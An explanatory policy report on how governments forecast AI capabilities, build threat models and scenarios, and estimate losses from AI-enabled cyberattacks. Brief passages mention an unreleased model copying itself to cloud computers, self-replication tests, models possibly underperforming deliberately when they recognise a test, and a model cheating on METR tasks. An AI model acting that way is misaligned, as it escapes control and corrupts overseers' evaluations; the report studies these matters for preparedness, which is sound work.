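# How governments prepare for advanced AI with forecasts, threat models and scenarios

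## What government threat modelling and scenario planning for AI consist of

Governments plan for floods, pandemics and wars, and since about 2023 some have begun to plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way, using threat modelling and scenario planning. In threat modelling, officials trace how an AI system, or a person using one, could cause serious harm, and look for points where somebody could intervene. In scenario planning, they describe several quite different futures and check whether current policy would work in each. They do this early so that they don't discover during an emergency that no department is responsible for the problem, or that no minister has the legal power to deal with it.

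The work produces forecasts, threat models, scenarios and contingency plans, which people often confuse. A single invented case shows how they differ.

### One stolen model, four documents

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals an AI model from a British company. It now has the files that hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with those files and enough computers can run the model without the company's monitoring or safeguards.

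A forecast is a statement of how likely something is to happen by a given date, which people can later score. A forecast of the theft might read: "There is a 10 per cent chance that, before 1 January 2029, someone outside the company obtains a complete copy of the weights of one of the five most capable models." Without the word "complete" and the date, nobody could settle afterwards whether the forecaster had been right. A minister can use the forecast to judge how much to worry about the theft, but not to decide what to do about it.

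A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, against which target, and where someone could intervene. For example, suppose an intelligence service recruits an engineer at an AI company who has access to a model's weights. The engineer copies the weights out in small pieces over several weeks. The service then runs the model in a data centre abroad and uses it to find security flaws in the software of British hospitals. Each step suggests a countermeasure. The company could require two people to approve access to the weights, or cap the amount of data that leaves its servers, and the hospitals could fix their software faster. A threat model doesn't need to include a date for the attack, though analysts sometimes attach a probability to each step.

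A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future that planners use to test plans, not to predict what will happen. A scenario might set the theft in 2028, when two companies are far ahead of the rest and London and Washington are quarrelling over trade. The company waits nine days before telling anyone because it is raising money, and a newspaper reports the theft first. A government whose plan starts with a prompt telephone call from the company can see that the plan would fail in this world. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, gave theft a similar place in its 2025 scenarios for advanced AI. It classed security at AI companies as a driver of other developments, with weak security making it more likely that powerful models leak to the public and letting China catch up with the United States quickly.

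A contingency plan sets out what named people will do if a specified event occurs, and under what powers. For the theft, it would state who takes the company's call outside office hours, which minister decides, what law allows the government to order a cloud provider to disconnect a customer, and who warns the hospitals. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) consider a similar case, in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it and which agency would be responsible, and point out that officials can answer these questions for the present day without knowing how likely the escape is.

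### Predict then act

Most government risk planning starts from likelihood. Analysts list the risks, estimate how probable and how damaging each one is, rank them, and prepare most for those at the top. Specialists call this "predict then act".

An invented example shows both the appeal and the weakness of ranking risks by expected cost. A river flood with a 1-in-50 chance each year and £4 billion of damage has an expected cost of £80 million a year (0.02 × £4 billion). For the stolen model, everyone might agree that the resulting attack would cost £20 billion, while one expert puts the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10. The expected cost is then either £20 million a year, well below the flood, or £2 billion, twenty-five times above it. Averaging the two probabilities gives about £1 billion a year, which neither expert believes and which comes almost entirely from the higher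 estimate.

That is a mild case of deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. Real disagreements about AI are at least as wide. For the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), officials asked experts when artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people across most tasks, would first arrive. Their answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Lempert and Miro, in *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, a training course on climate planning, teach that predict-then-act methods work well when uncertainties are small but can fail when they are deep.

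A correct ranking may not help much either if the plans fit one version of the event too closely. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues recount. The pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus that people without symptoms could pass on, and the preparations had not allowed for that.

### Monitor and adapt

In the alternative, "monitor and adapt", planners start with a proposed plan and identify the futures in which it would fail. They choose first measures that would work tolerably well in most of the futures they can describe. They then pick signposts, which are observable signs that the world is moving towards a particular scenario, and prepare further measures to take if those signs appear.

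In the invented case, suppose a trained team with the legal power to cut off data-centre customers costs £50 million a year and would reduce the damage from £20 billion to £8 billion. The saving is £12 billion, so the team pays for itself if the yearly chance of an attack exceeds £50 million divided by £12 billion, or about 1 in 240. The two experts still disagree about the chance, but now they only need to argue about whether it is above that figure. A government may also compare its possible mistakes. Paying for the team wastes £50 million in a year when no theft occurs, while not paying loses almost £12 billion in avoidable damage if one does. A government that mainly wants to avoid the worse mistake will pay for the team, then watch for signs that it should spend more, such as more attempts to break into AI companies.

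One objection is that a government could use this reasoning to justify almost any affordable precaution against any sufficiently dreadful scenario, so much depends on who chooses the scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues, who favour this approach, give every scenario equal weight but concede that their method is not neutral, because the mix of scenarios then acts as the weighting. A collection with ten scenarios about cyberattacks and two about pandemics, for example, will produce a list of measures that mostly suits cyberattacks.

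Predict then act also has some advantages. A finance ministry deciding whether to spend a pound on flood walls or AI security needs a common scale, however rough. Mengesha and colleagues say that their ratings rank priorities but don't show how to divide the budget. Probabilities also help with accountability, because Parliament can check a forecaster's record over fifty forecasts but can't show that an official who called something "plausible" was wrong. Exploring many futures takes staff time, which is wasted where good records exist and everyone agrees how the system works.

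A sensible government uses both risk rankings and scenario planning, and must decide which risks to handle with each. A ranking should guide spending when the order of risks stays the same across the range of expert estimates. For many AI risks, those estimates currently vary too widely for that.

### Where the methods came from

Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the Air Force, began using scenarios for planning in the 1950s. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes Kahn's scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that led to nuclear war with the Soviet Union or away from it. Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, brought the idea into business, where they used "scenario" to mean a future state of the world, regardless of the steps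 that led to it. Both meanings survive in AI planning, because a crisis exercise needs a sequence of events, while a long-term policy review usually needs a set of contrasting worlds.

Shell's early scenarios did not help its managers make decisions, according to Wack's own account, *Scenarios* (1985). Planners at Shell's French company combined the possible answers to two open questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, to get four scenarios. A later set of four, presented to Shell's top management, was internally consistent and covered a wide range of outcomes, but it did not help either. Wack concluded that the planners had only put numbers on uncertainties that every manager already knew about, and that managers needed to see what was uncertain separated from what was already settled. His example was monsoon rain on the upper Ganges.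 Once it has fallen, anyone who knows the river can say which towns will flood and on roughly which day. The planners then studied the oil-producing countries one by one and worked out that Iran would come to prefer higher prices to higher output, because its reserves would start to shrink within the decade. The editors of the *Harvard Business Review* credited the method with preparing Shell's managers for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing.

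That story has become a legend among consultants, but the historian Jenny Andersson, drawing on archives in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), found that Shell also used scenarios to influence opinion. The first scenarios circulated among British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Later ones presented multinational companies as the natural leaders of a world without limits to growth. Scenarios written by AI companies may also be meant to influence the officials who read them.

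Wack refused to attach probabilities to scenarios because he thought managers would then treat them as forecasts and stop thinking. Wilson's team at General Electric did attach them, though Wilson later came to agree with Wack. Millett, drawing on more than a hundred of his own projects, argues that without probabilities people favour the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to match the organisation's habits and wishes. He says probabilities force them to consider likely futures they dislike. His evidence is his own experience rather than a controlled comparison, and he made his living from a method that used probabilities, but the danger he describes is easy to recognise in government.

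The later field, decision making under deep uncertainty, also grew largely out of RAND. In 1982, while a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who built computer simulations of combat to predict the coming war. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to give insight. During the 1990s and 2000s, RAND researchers developed that answer into a method of running a model many times under different assumptions to find the conditions in which a plan fails. Dutch flood planners, American defence planners and financial supervisors have used methods of this kind. The best-developed applications are in water and climate, where engineers can use tested models of rivers and reservoirs. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will affect a country, so planners have to use expert judgement in place of a simulation.

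### How AI entered government foresight

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The results came out that October as an annex to *Frontier AI* (2023), a government discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit. The annex included five scenarios for 2030. Both documents stated that they were not government policy, and they described risks without committing any department to act.

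The fuller report on those scenarios joined the same collection in April 2025. GO-Science published a new set in June 2026, which Aldane (2026), in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, described as a tool for making policy more robust. A month later the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, reported on a test of all 23 of the state's general capabilities for responding to emergencies. For the first time, the test included a team whose job was to find its weaknesses. The scenarios and the test remain largely separate pieces of work. Mengesha and colleagues observe that GO-Science explores possible worlds without working out what the state must be able to do in them, and that no British body has the job of working this out for AI. They have piloted a way to do so, in which a small team rated 13 of 65 capabilities.

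### Why AI is harder to plan for than a flood

A flood agency owns its river gauges, but the companies that build the most capable AI models hold most of the evidence about them. In 2023 the UK government acknowledged that these companies may know more than outsiders about what their next models will do and when. It also listed problems that better access alone would not solve: experts disagree about how to measure progress, the tools for testing models are limited, and even the developers cannot fully explain how their systems work. Companies also have reasons to distort what they disclose. They may overstate their models' capabilities to attract investors, or understate them when facing regulation. A government that relies on their forecasts therefore has to adjust for bias without knowing its size or direction.

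The speed of AI progress also makes planning difficult. River defences take decades to build, but rivers change slowly too. In 2023 the UK government described AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, as prone to getting stuck in loops. Eighteen months later, one of CFG's central uncertainties was whether agents would make AI research at least three times faster, in which case each advance would help bring about the next. CFG had to keep revising its scenarios during the eight months it spent on them. A planning cycle of two or three years is quite normal for a national risk assessment, but the facts it started from can easily be out of date before it ends.

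Threat modelling for AI is also difficult because there have been few disasters to learn from. Hydrologists can estimate a 1-in-100-year flood from a long record of smaller ones, and epidemiologists can compare past influenza pandemics. No such record exists for the theft of a highly capable model or for an AI system that its operators cannot shut down. Smaller incidents help with the early steps of a threat model, but they give little idea of how often the whole chain of events would occur. This creates a problem for the British national security risk assessment, which leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Applying these cut-offs to a new kind of AI risk requires estimates of its timing and likelihood, which nobody can yet make well.

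### The sequence of tasks

An official who took the work in order would go through these steps, returning to the first whenever the technology moved:

1. Forecast what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. This gives the threat models a dated range of capabilities to assume.
2. Model the cyber, biological, loss-of-control and economic threats. The resulting chains of events supply material for scenarios.
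3. Build a set of scenarios, which yields contrasting worlds for testing policy and the observable differences between them.
4. Turn those differences into signposts, and agree the level of each at which a named body takes a named action. The output is a list of actions the state may have to take at short notice.
5. Work out which legal powers, skills and equipment those actions need, and write contingency plans around them.
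6. Rehearse the plans in invented crises, so as to produce a record of what went wrong.
7. Give every failure on that record an owner and a deadline, and have someone independent check the repair. The findings go back to the forecasters and planners for the next round.

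## Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do

Threat models and scenarios both rest on assumptions about what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Officials can draw these assumptions from four sources. Tests of current models suit decisions due within a few months. To look a year or two ahead, officials can extend a trend if someone has measured the same ability in the same way for long enough. Where no such measurements exist, as with the damage a new ability might do, structured questioning of experts is often the only option. The fourth source is a forecasting tournament, in which many people give probabilities on precise questions and the organisers later score them. Tournaments take longer to become useful, but they show who tends to be right.

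### Testing current models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how a government can test AI models directly. The institute (AISI) examined more than 30 advanced models in its first two years. Its staff asked the models chemistry and biology questions, had them write laboratory instructions, and gave them hacking problems of graded difficulty. They usually ran each task ten times per model. In some studies, they also compared people who had an AI system with people who had only the internet.

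In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5 per cent of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 more than 40 per cent. In early 2023 models could complete cyber tasks that take a person under ten minutes with a 50 per cent success rate. By mid-2025 they could do the same for tasks that take over an hour, and AISI estimated that this task length was doubling about every eight months or faster. Models overtook biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions in 2024. In tests of self-replication, where a model tries to copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

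AISI says that none of this should be treated as a forecast, and it thinks its tests may understate what models can do. A model's score depends partly on the tools and instructions that testers give it. On one set of programming problems in late 2024, the best add-on tools from outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent. A success shows that a model can do a task, but a model may also fail a task it can do, either because the testers set it up badly or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

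### METR's time horizon

A score of 60 per cent on a hacking test and a score of 40 per cent on a biology test are not on a common scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI models, proposed using the time a skilled person needs for the same task as a common unit. The unit works because human time predicted quite well whether a model would succeed on METR's software and reasoning tasks.

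METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

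OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. A forum user noted at the time that its horizon for 80 per cent success was only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points imply a b of about 0.8, and so a roughly one in four chance of success on an eight-hour task. A government should therefore consider tasks well beyond the headline horizon if it worries about a rare success, such as one working cyberattack in four attempts, but should keep to tasks well below it if it wants to rely on AI for its own work.

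People often misread the measure. GPT-5's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes is how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. Its even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Extending the trend

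*AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) cites METR time horizons of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is an increase of about 180 times in 23 months, or one doubling roughly every 3.1 months for about 7.5 doublings.

A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long as 12 hours, so it lies another 3.8 doublings away. When models get there depends on the pace:

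| Doubling time | Months after February 2026 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months | 12 | February 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 27 | Spring 2028 |

METR originally estimated the doubling time at seven months. It then revised its tasks, and *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an online essay, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

The dates in the table look more exact than they are. The 12-hour figure came from one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. With 5.3 hours as the end point, the same calculation gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, and models reach a time horizon of one working month in August 2027. With 66 hours, the doubling time is 2.3 months, and they would have reached it in May 2026. David Rein of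 METR, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

The trend's starting point is also a problem. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. A model that can do four-minute tasks is therefore already close to doing half-hour ones. Yet the increase from 4 to 30 minutes accounts for 2.9 of the 7.5 doublings in the sum above, so a trend that starts at 4 minutes probably overstates how fast models will progress from 12 hours.

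Another check gives more support to the estimated pace of progress. METR treats its figures for how long tasks take people as exact, although some rest on a few attempts or on a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for that uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had recruited more skilled people for its harder tasks, which would also affect the doubling time.

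METR has also been running out of long tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR labelled any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR also routinely checks its runs for cheating and rescores them where necessary, but according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, in June 2026 it considered none of its horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reliable because the model had cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

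METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and used much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was still doubling about every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September, seven months after the 12-hour figure. In that time, 12 hours would have grown to 57 with a doubling time of 3.1 months, to about 40 with one of 4 months, and to 24 with one of 7 months. The working week fits a four-month doubling time best, but only loosely, because METR had changed its tasks in between. It is still evidence against a seven-month doubling time.

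### Asking experts

For most of the harms that worry governments, there is no trend to extrapolate. Forecasters can instead question experts in rounds, using the Delphi method. Participants answer alone, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then change their own. This gives a famous professor less influence than in a meeting.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. For each risk within their expertise, participants spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if governments and companies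 carried on as usual. They put that chance at 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21 per cent for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. Both estimates fell to about 12 per cent on the assumption that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

These numbers have several limitations. The study counted either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single bad cyberattack could cause a loss that large without killing anyone. Earlier tournaments used higher thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, and their participants put the chance by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do. The ranking is also imprecise, because the average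 severity scores of the top five risks are all between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

The study also asked about harm, and an estimate of harm depends on what AI will be able to do, who will use it and how well the defences hold. An official who wants a capability forecast should ask experts a narrower question, such as "Will any publicly available model complete at least half of this set of 40-hour tasks before 1 January 2028?" The experts' written reasons are often more useful than their percentages, because a threat modeller can check the reasons.

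### Scoring forecasters

Tournament organisers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster answers two questions and both events happen:

- Forecast of 80 per cent: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Forecast of 30 per cent: (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

The average is 0.265. Lower is better, so this forecaster did slightly worse than someone who answered 50 per cent to every question, which would score 0.25. Forecasters score best on average by giving the probability they believe, which is the main attraction of the method.

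The score barely distinguishes good from bad forecasts of rare disasters. If an event has a 1 per cent chance each year, a forecaster who always says 1 per cent will average 0.0099, and one who always says "impossible" will average 0.0100. No government could tell the two forecasters apart by their scores within a century. Tournaments therefore work best on the early steps of a threat model, such as whether an AI system will pass a given hacking test by next summer.

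In a 2022 tournament, the American Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. AI experts gave this a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters, people who had done very well in earlier tournaments, gave it 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which left the experts with a Brier score of about 0.84 and the superforecasters with about 0.95. One question cannot settle who forecasts better, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who forecast elections and wars well will also forecast AI well.

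### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasters have expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly persuasive, and that such progress might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached just over a quarter of that. The same month, a commenter in a thread started by tdo pointed out that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, required a score of 85 per cent on a programming test by the end of August. The best model scored about 75 per cent.

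By early 2026, forecasts erred in the opposite direction. On 14 January Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40. The best model at the time managed about five hours, and the old trend pointed to a little under 20 by December. Within seven weeks Cotra had withdrawn the forecast as far too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR reportedly measured a horizon of one working week in November. If that is about right, the outcome is near the top of her first range and well below her second guess. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but this had not happened by November 2026.

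In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a target of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It declared the target met that month in *Research acceleration* (2026), which defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the target, the definition and the measurements, so this is weaker evidence than a result that an outsider scored.

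AI systems improved fastest in mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI launched the fourth and hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the problems had become too easy to show differences between the best models.

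On tasks that a computer can mark, forecasts have more often been too low than too high, and the largest errors were underestimates. The forecasts that were too high came mostly from people who expected a sudden jump in 2025. The sample is small, and people who publish their own mistakes may not be typical. It still suggests that forecasters could improve predictions of this kind by keeping the central estimate near the recent trend and widening the range, more upwards than downwards.

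### Test scores and real work

The correction does not apply to ordinary work. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how agents performed inside the company. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and that they failed 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently. If agents at OpenAI succeed about half the time on these research tasks, their horizon there is at most four hours, a tenth of the working week that METR reportedly measured.

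Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the comparison at 80 per cent reliability and finds a wider gap. He estimated the METR horizons of recent models from an index of benchmark scores, and his estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are rough because he didn't use METR's own measurements and because, as his critics replied, staff may give agents some tasks that nobody could finish.

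The direction of the gap is much less doubtful, because METR also found that its agents did worse on messier tasks than on its usual ones, which are self-contained and have a clear test of success. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easier where a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to other work.

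The figure an official should use depends on the threat. A break-in to a computer network either works or fails, so an attacker's AI agent gets clear feedback, as it would in METR's tasks, and it is prudent to assume the longer horizon. The workplace figures are a better guide to whether AI could replace an accountant, whose work involves clients, half-remembered conversations and judgements that nobody can assess for months.

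A deeper problem with every trend line is that equal steps on its scale may not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts measures of AI with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody can say whether a rise from 5 to 50 per cent on a benchmark is a bigger improvement than one from 50 to 95. Hours of human work have the same weakness, as Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes illustrates. Officials can avoid some of this problem by forecasting a specific event, such as a model breaking into a particular type of network unaided, rather than a score.

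### Unreleased models and computing power

METR publishes horizons only for models that the public can use, and each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. It warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Companies use their newest models internally first, so a forecast from public data starts out of date. Earlier in November, METR had studied whether Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research and concluded that they might be doubling the pace of progress there. According to Naam, Anthropic made METR remove the most persuasive evidence before publication. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, follow some months behind the best public ones, so governments usually get a little more warning of what will be widely available.

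Governments have hoped to avoid this problem by tracking computing power. Data centres are hard to hide, and a regulator can in principle count the operations used to train a model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reasons to doubt this approach in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that recent gains had come more from better methods than from extra computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

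Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 10^25 in two years, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss it. Kaplan of Anthropic, a company with an interest in how governments regulate computing, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Total computing power remains useful for judging which companies and countries can compete at all, but it is a poor guide to what a particular model can do.

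### A standing assessment team

AISI measures what models can do but does not offer forecasts, and GO-Science treated the likelihood of its scenarios as out of scope. Neither publication therefore gives ministers the probability that AI will have a particular ability by a particular date. In April 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute in London, argued for a standing assessment function in government.

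The forecasting record supports the idea of a permanent forecasting team. Cotra's forecast lasted seven weeks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath was useful for 14 months, both shorter than the usual planning cycle. A permanent team could keep about twenty questions open at a time, each tied to a step in a threat model. It would update its probabilities every quarter and publish its Brier scores as questions were resolved. It would need access to unreleased models and to companies' records of how agents perform at work, and money to pay skilled people to attempt long tasks that no company has seen.

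It makes sense to house the new team within AISI, because a separate team would compete with AISI for the few people who can do this testing. An official number could discourage departments from thinking about other outcomes, as Wack feared when he kept probabilities out of Shell's scenarios. The team should publish every forecaster's estimate alongside the average, so ministers can see when the forecasters disagree.

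## Modelling AI-enabled cyberattacks

Once officials have a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, they can start working out what harm might follow. Cyberattacks are the easiest threat to learn to model because they happen constantly and leave some records. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which leads Britain's defence against them, counted 429 incidents in its 2025 review and classed 204 as nationally significant, according to POST, the research office that briefs the British Parliament.

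### From attackers to losses

Analysts first identify the possible attackers and what each wants. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers into five levels, from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A criminal gang usually wants money, so it targets companies that can pay. A hostile state may want secrets, or the ability to cut off another country's electricity. Pairing every attacker with every target and method gives far too many combinations to model. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that have been common, left out those where they expected AI to make little difference, and dropped implausible pairings such as hobbyists attacking a power grid.

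The next step is to break the attack into broad stages that the attacker must complete. To extort money from a company, a gang has to get into its network, reach the important systems unnoticed and then do enough damage to make the company pay. For each stage, the analyst asks whether AI makes success more likely, quicker or cheaper. A stage where AI doesn't help can still hold up the whole attack. Then the analyst adds the defences at the stage where they work, and estimates the harm with a simple formula:

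expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose criminal gangs make 1,000 attempts a year to extort medium-sized British companies, and each success costs the victim £0.5 million. AI lets the gangs make twice as many attempts and improves their odds at every stage. The government then helps companies spot intruders sooner, which halves the intruders' chance of reaching important systems. All these numbers are invented.

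| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and better defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Reach important systems unnoticed | 20% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Do the damage | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 2% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Loss per success | £0.5 million | £0.5 million | £0.5 million |
| Expected yearly loss | £10 million | £50 million | £25 million |

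The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at its three stages, so halving any one of them halves the total. A government should therefore look for the stage where this is cheapest to do. Here the defences save £25 million a year, so they are worth buying if they cost less than that each year, although losses remain two and a half times what they were before AI.

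The success rate contributes slightly more to the increase than the number of attempts does. More attempts alone would have raised the loss from £10 million to £20 million, and a better success rate alone to £25 million. Murray and colleagues compare inputs by taking the logarithm of each multiplier, because logarithms, unlike the multipliers, can be added together. The logarithm is 0.92 for the success rate's multiplier of 2.5 and 0.69 for the attempts' multiplier of 2, so the success rate accounts for 57 per cent of the increase and attempts for 43 per cent.

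However, the input that AI changes most may not be the one that makes the estimate most uncertain. If the success rate with AI could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent, the yearly loss would be between £30 million and £80 million. If the loss per success could be anywhere from £0.1 million to £5 million, the range would be £10 million to £500 million. In that case, the government would learn more from a study of what attacks cost their victims than from another test of AI models.

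### Published models

The non-profit organisation SaferAI led the most detailed published attempt to model AI-enabled cyberattacks with real estimates. Murray and colleagues built nine models, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They estimated the yearly losses attackers would cause without useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with an AI that could solve every task in two public tests. The tests were Cybench, which has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking contests, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. The AI systems they took as the best of the time solved 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench.

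No data connect test scores to real-world damage, so the team asked experts. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study of ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment. Each expert had to give about 50 estimates, each with a highest and lowest plausible value. The team then used a computer to draw numbers at random from these ranges many times, producing a spread of possible yearly losses. Repeating the expert study for the other eight models would have been too much work, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI made by Anthropic, play five different cybersecurity experts.

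The best AI of 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase in email fraud. An AI with a perfect score on both tests increased them much further. The input that contributed most to the increase varied between models, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker, partly because more attempts bring a greater risk of getting caught.

The simulated experts are the weakest part of the study. On the one model that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected total losses to increase far more, in some cases by more than ten times as much. In two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk, which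 Murray and colleagues partly attribute to the simulated experts' narrow ranges. The large increase in email fraud is also poorly supported, because neither test measures how well an AI persuades people. Murray and colleagues suggest using the numbers to compare risks and advise against basing decisions on the exact values. Even some of the comparisons look unreliable, but the general finding that more capable AI means higher losses if defences stay the same is easier to believe.

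Defences will change, but this study leaves out how defenders respond. So does *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which sets the benefit of AI to defenders at zero and describes the resulting estimate of harm as an upper bound. The estimate is not quite an upper bound, because the model ties the number of extra attacks to the number of attackers today, and the paper acknowledges that fully automated attacks could exceed that limit.

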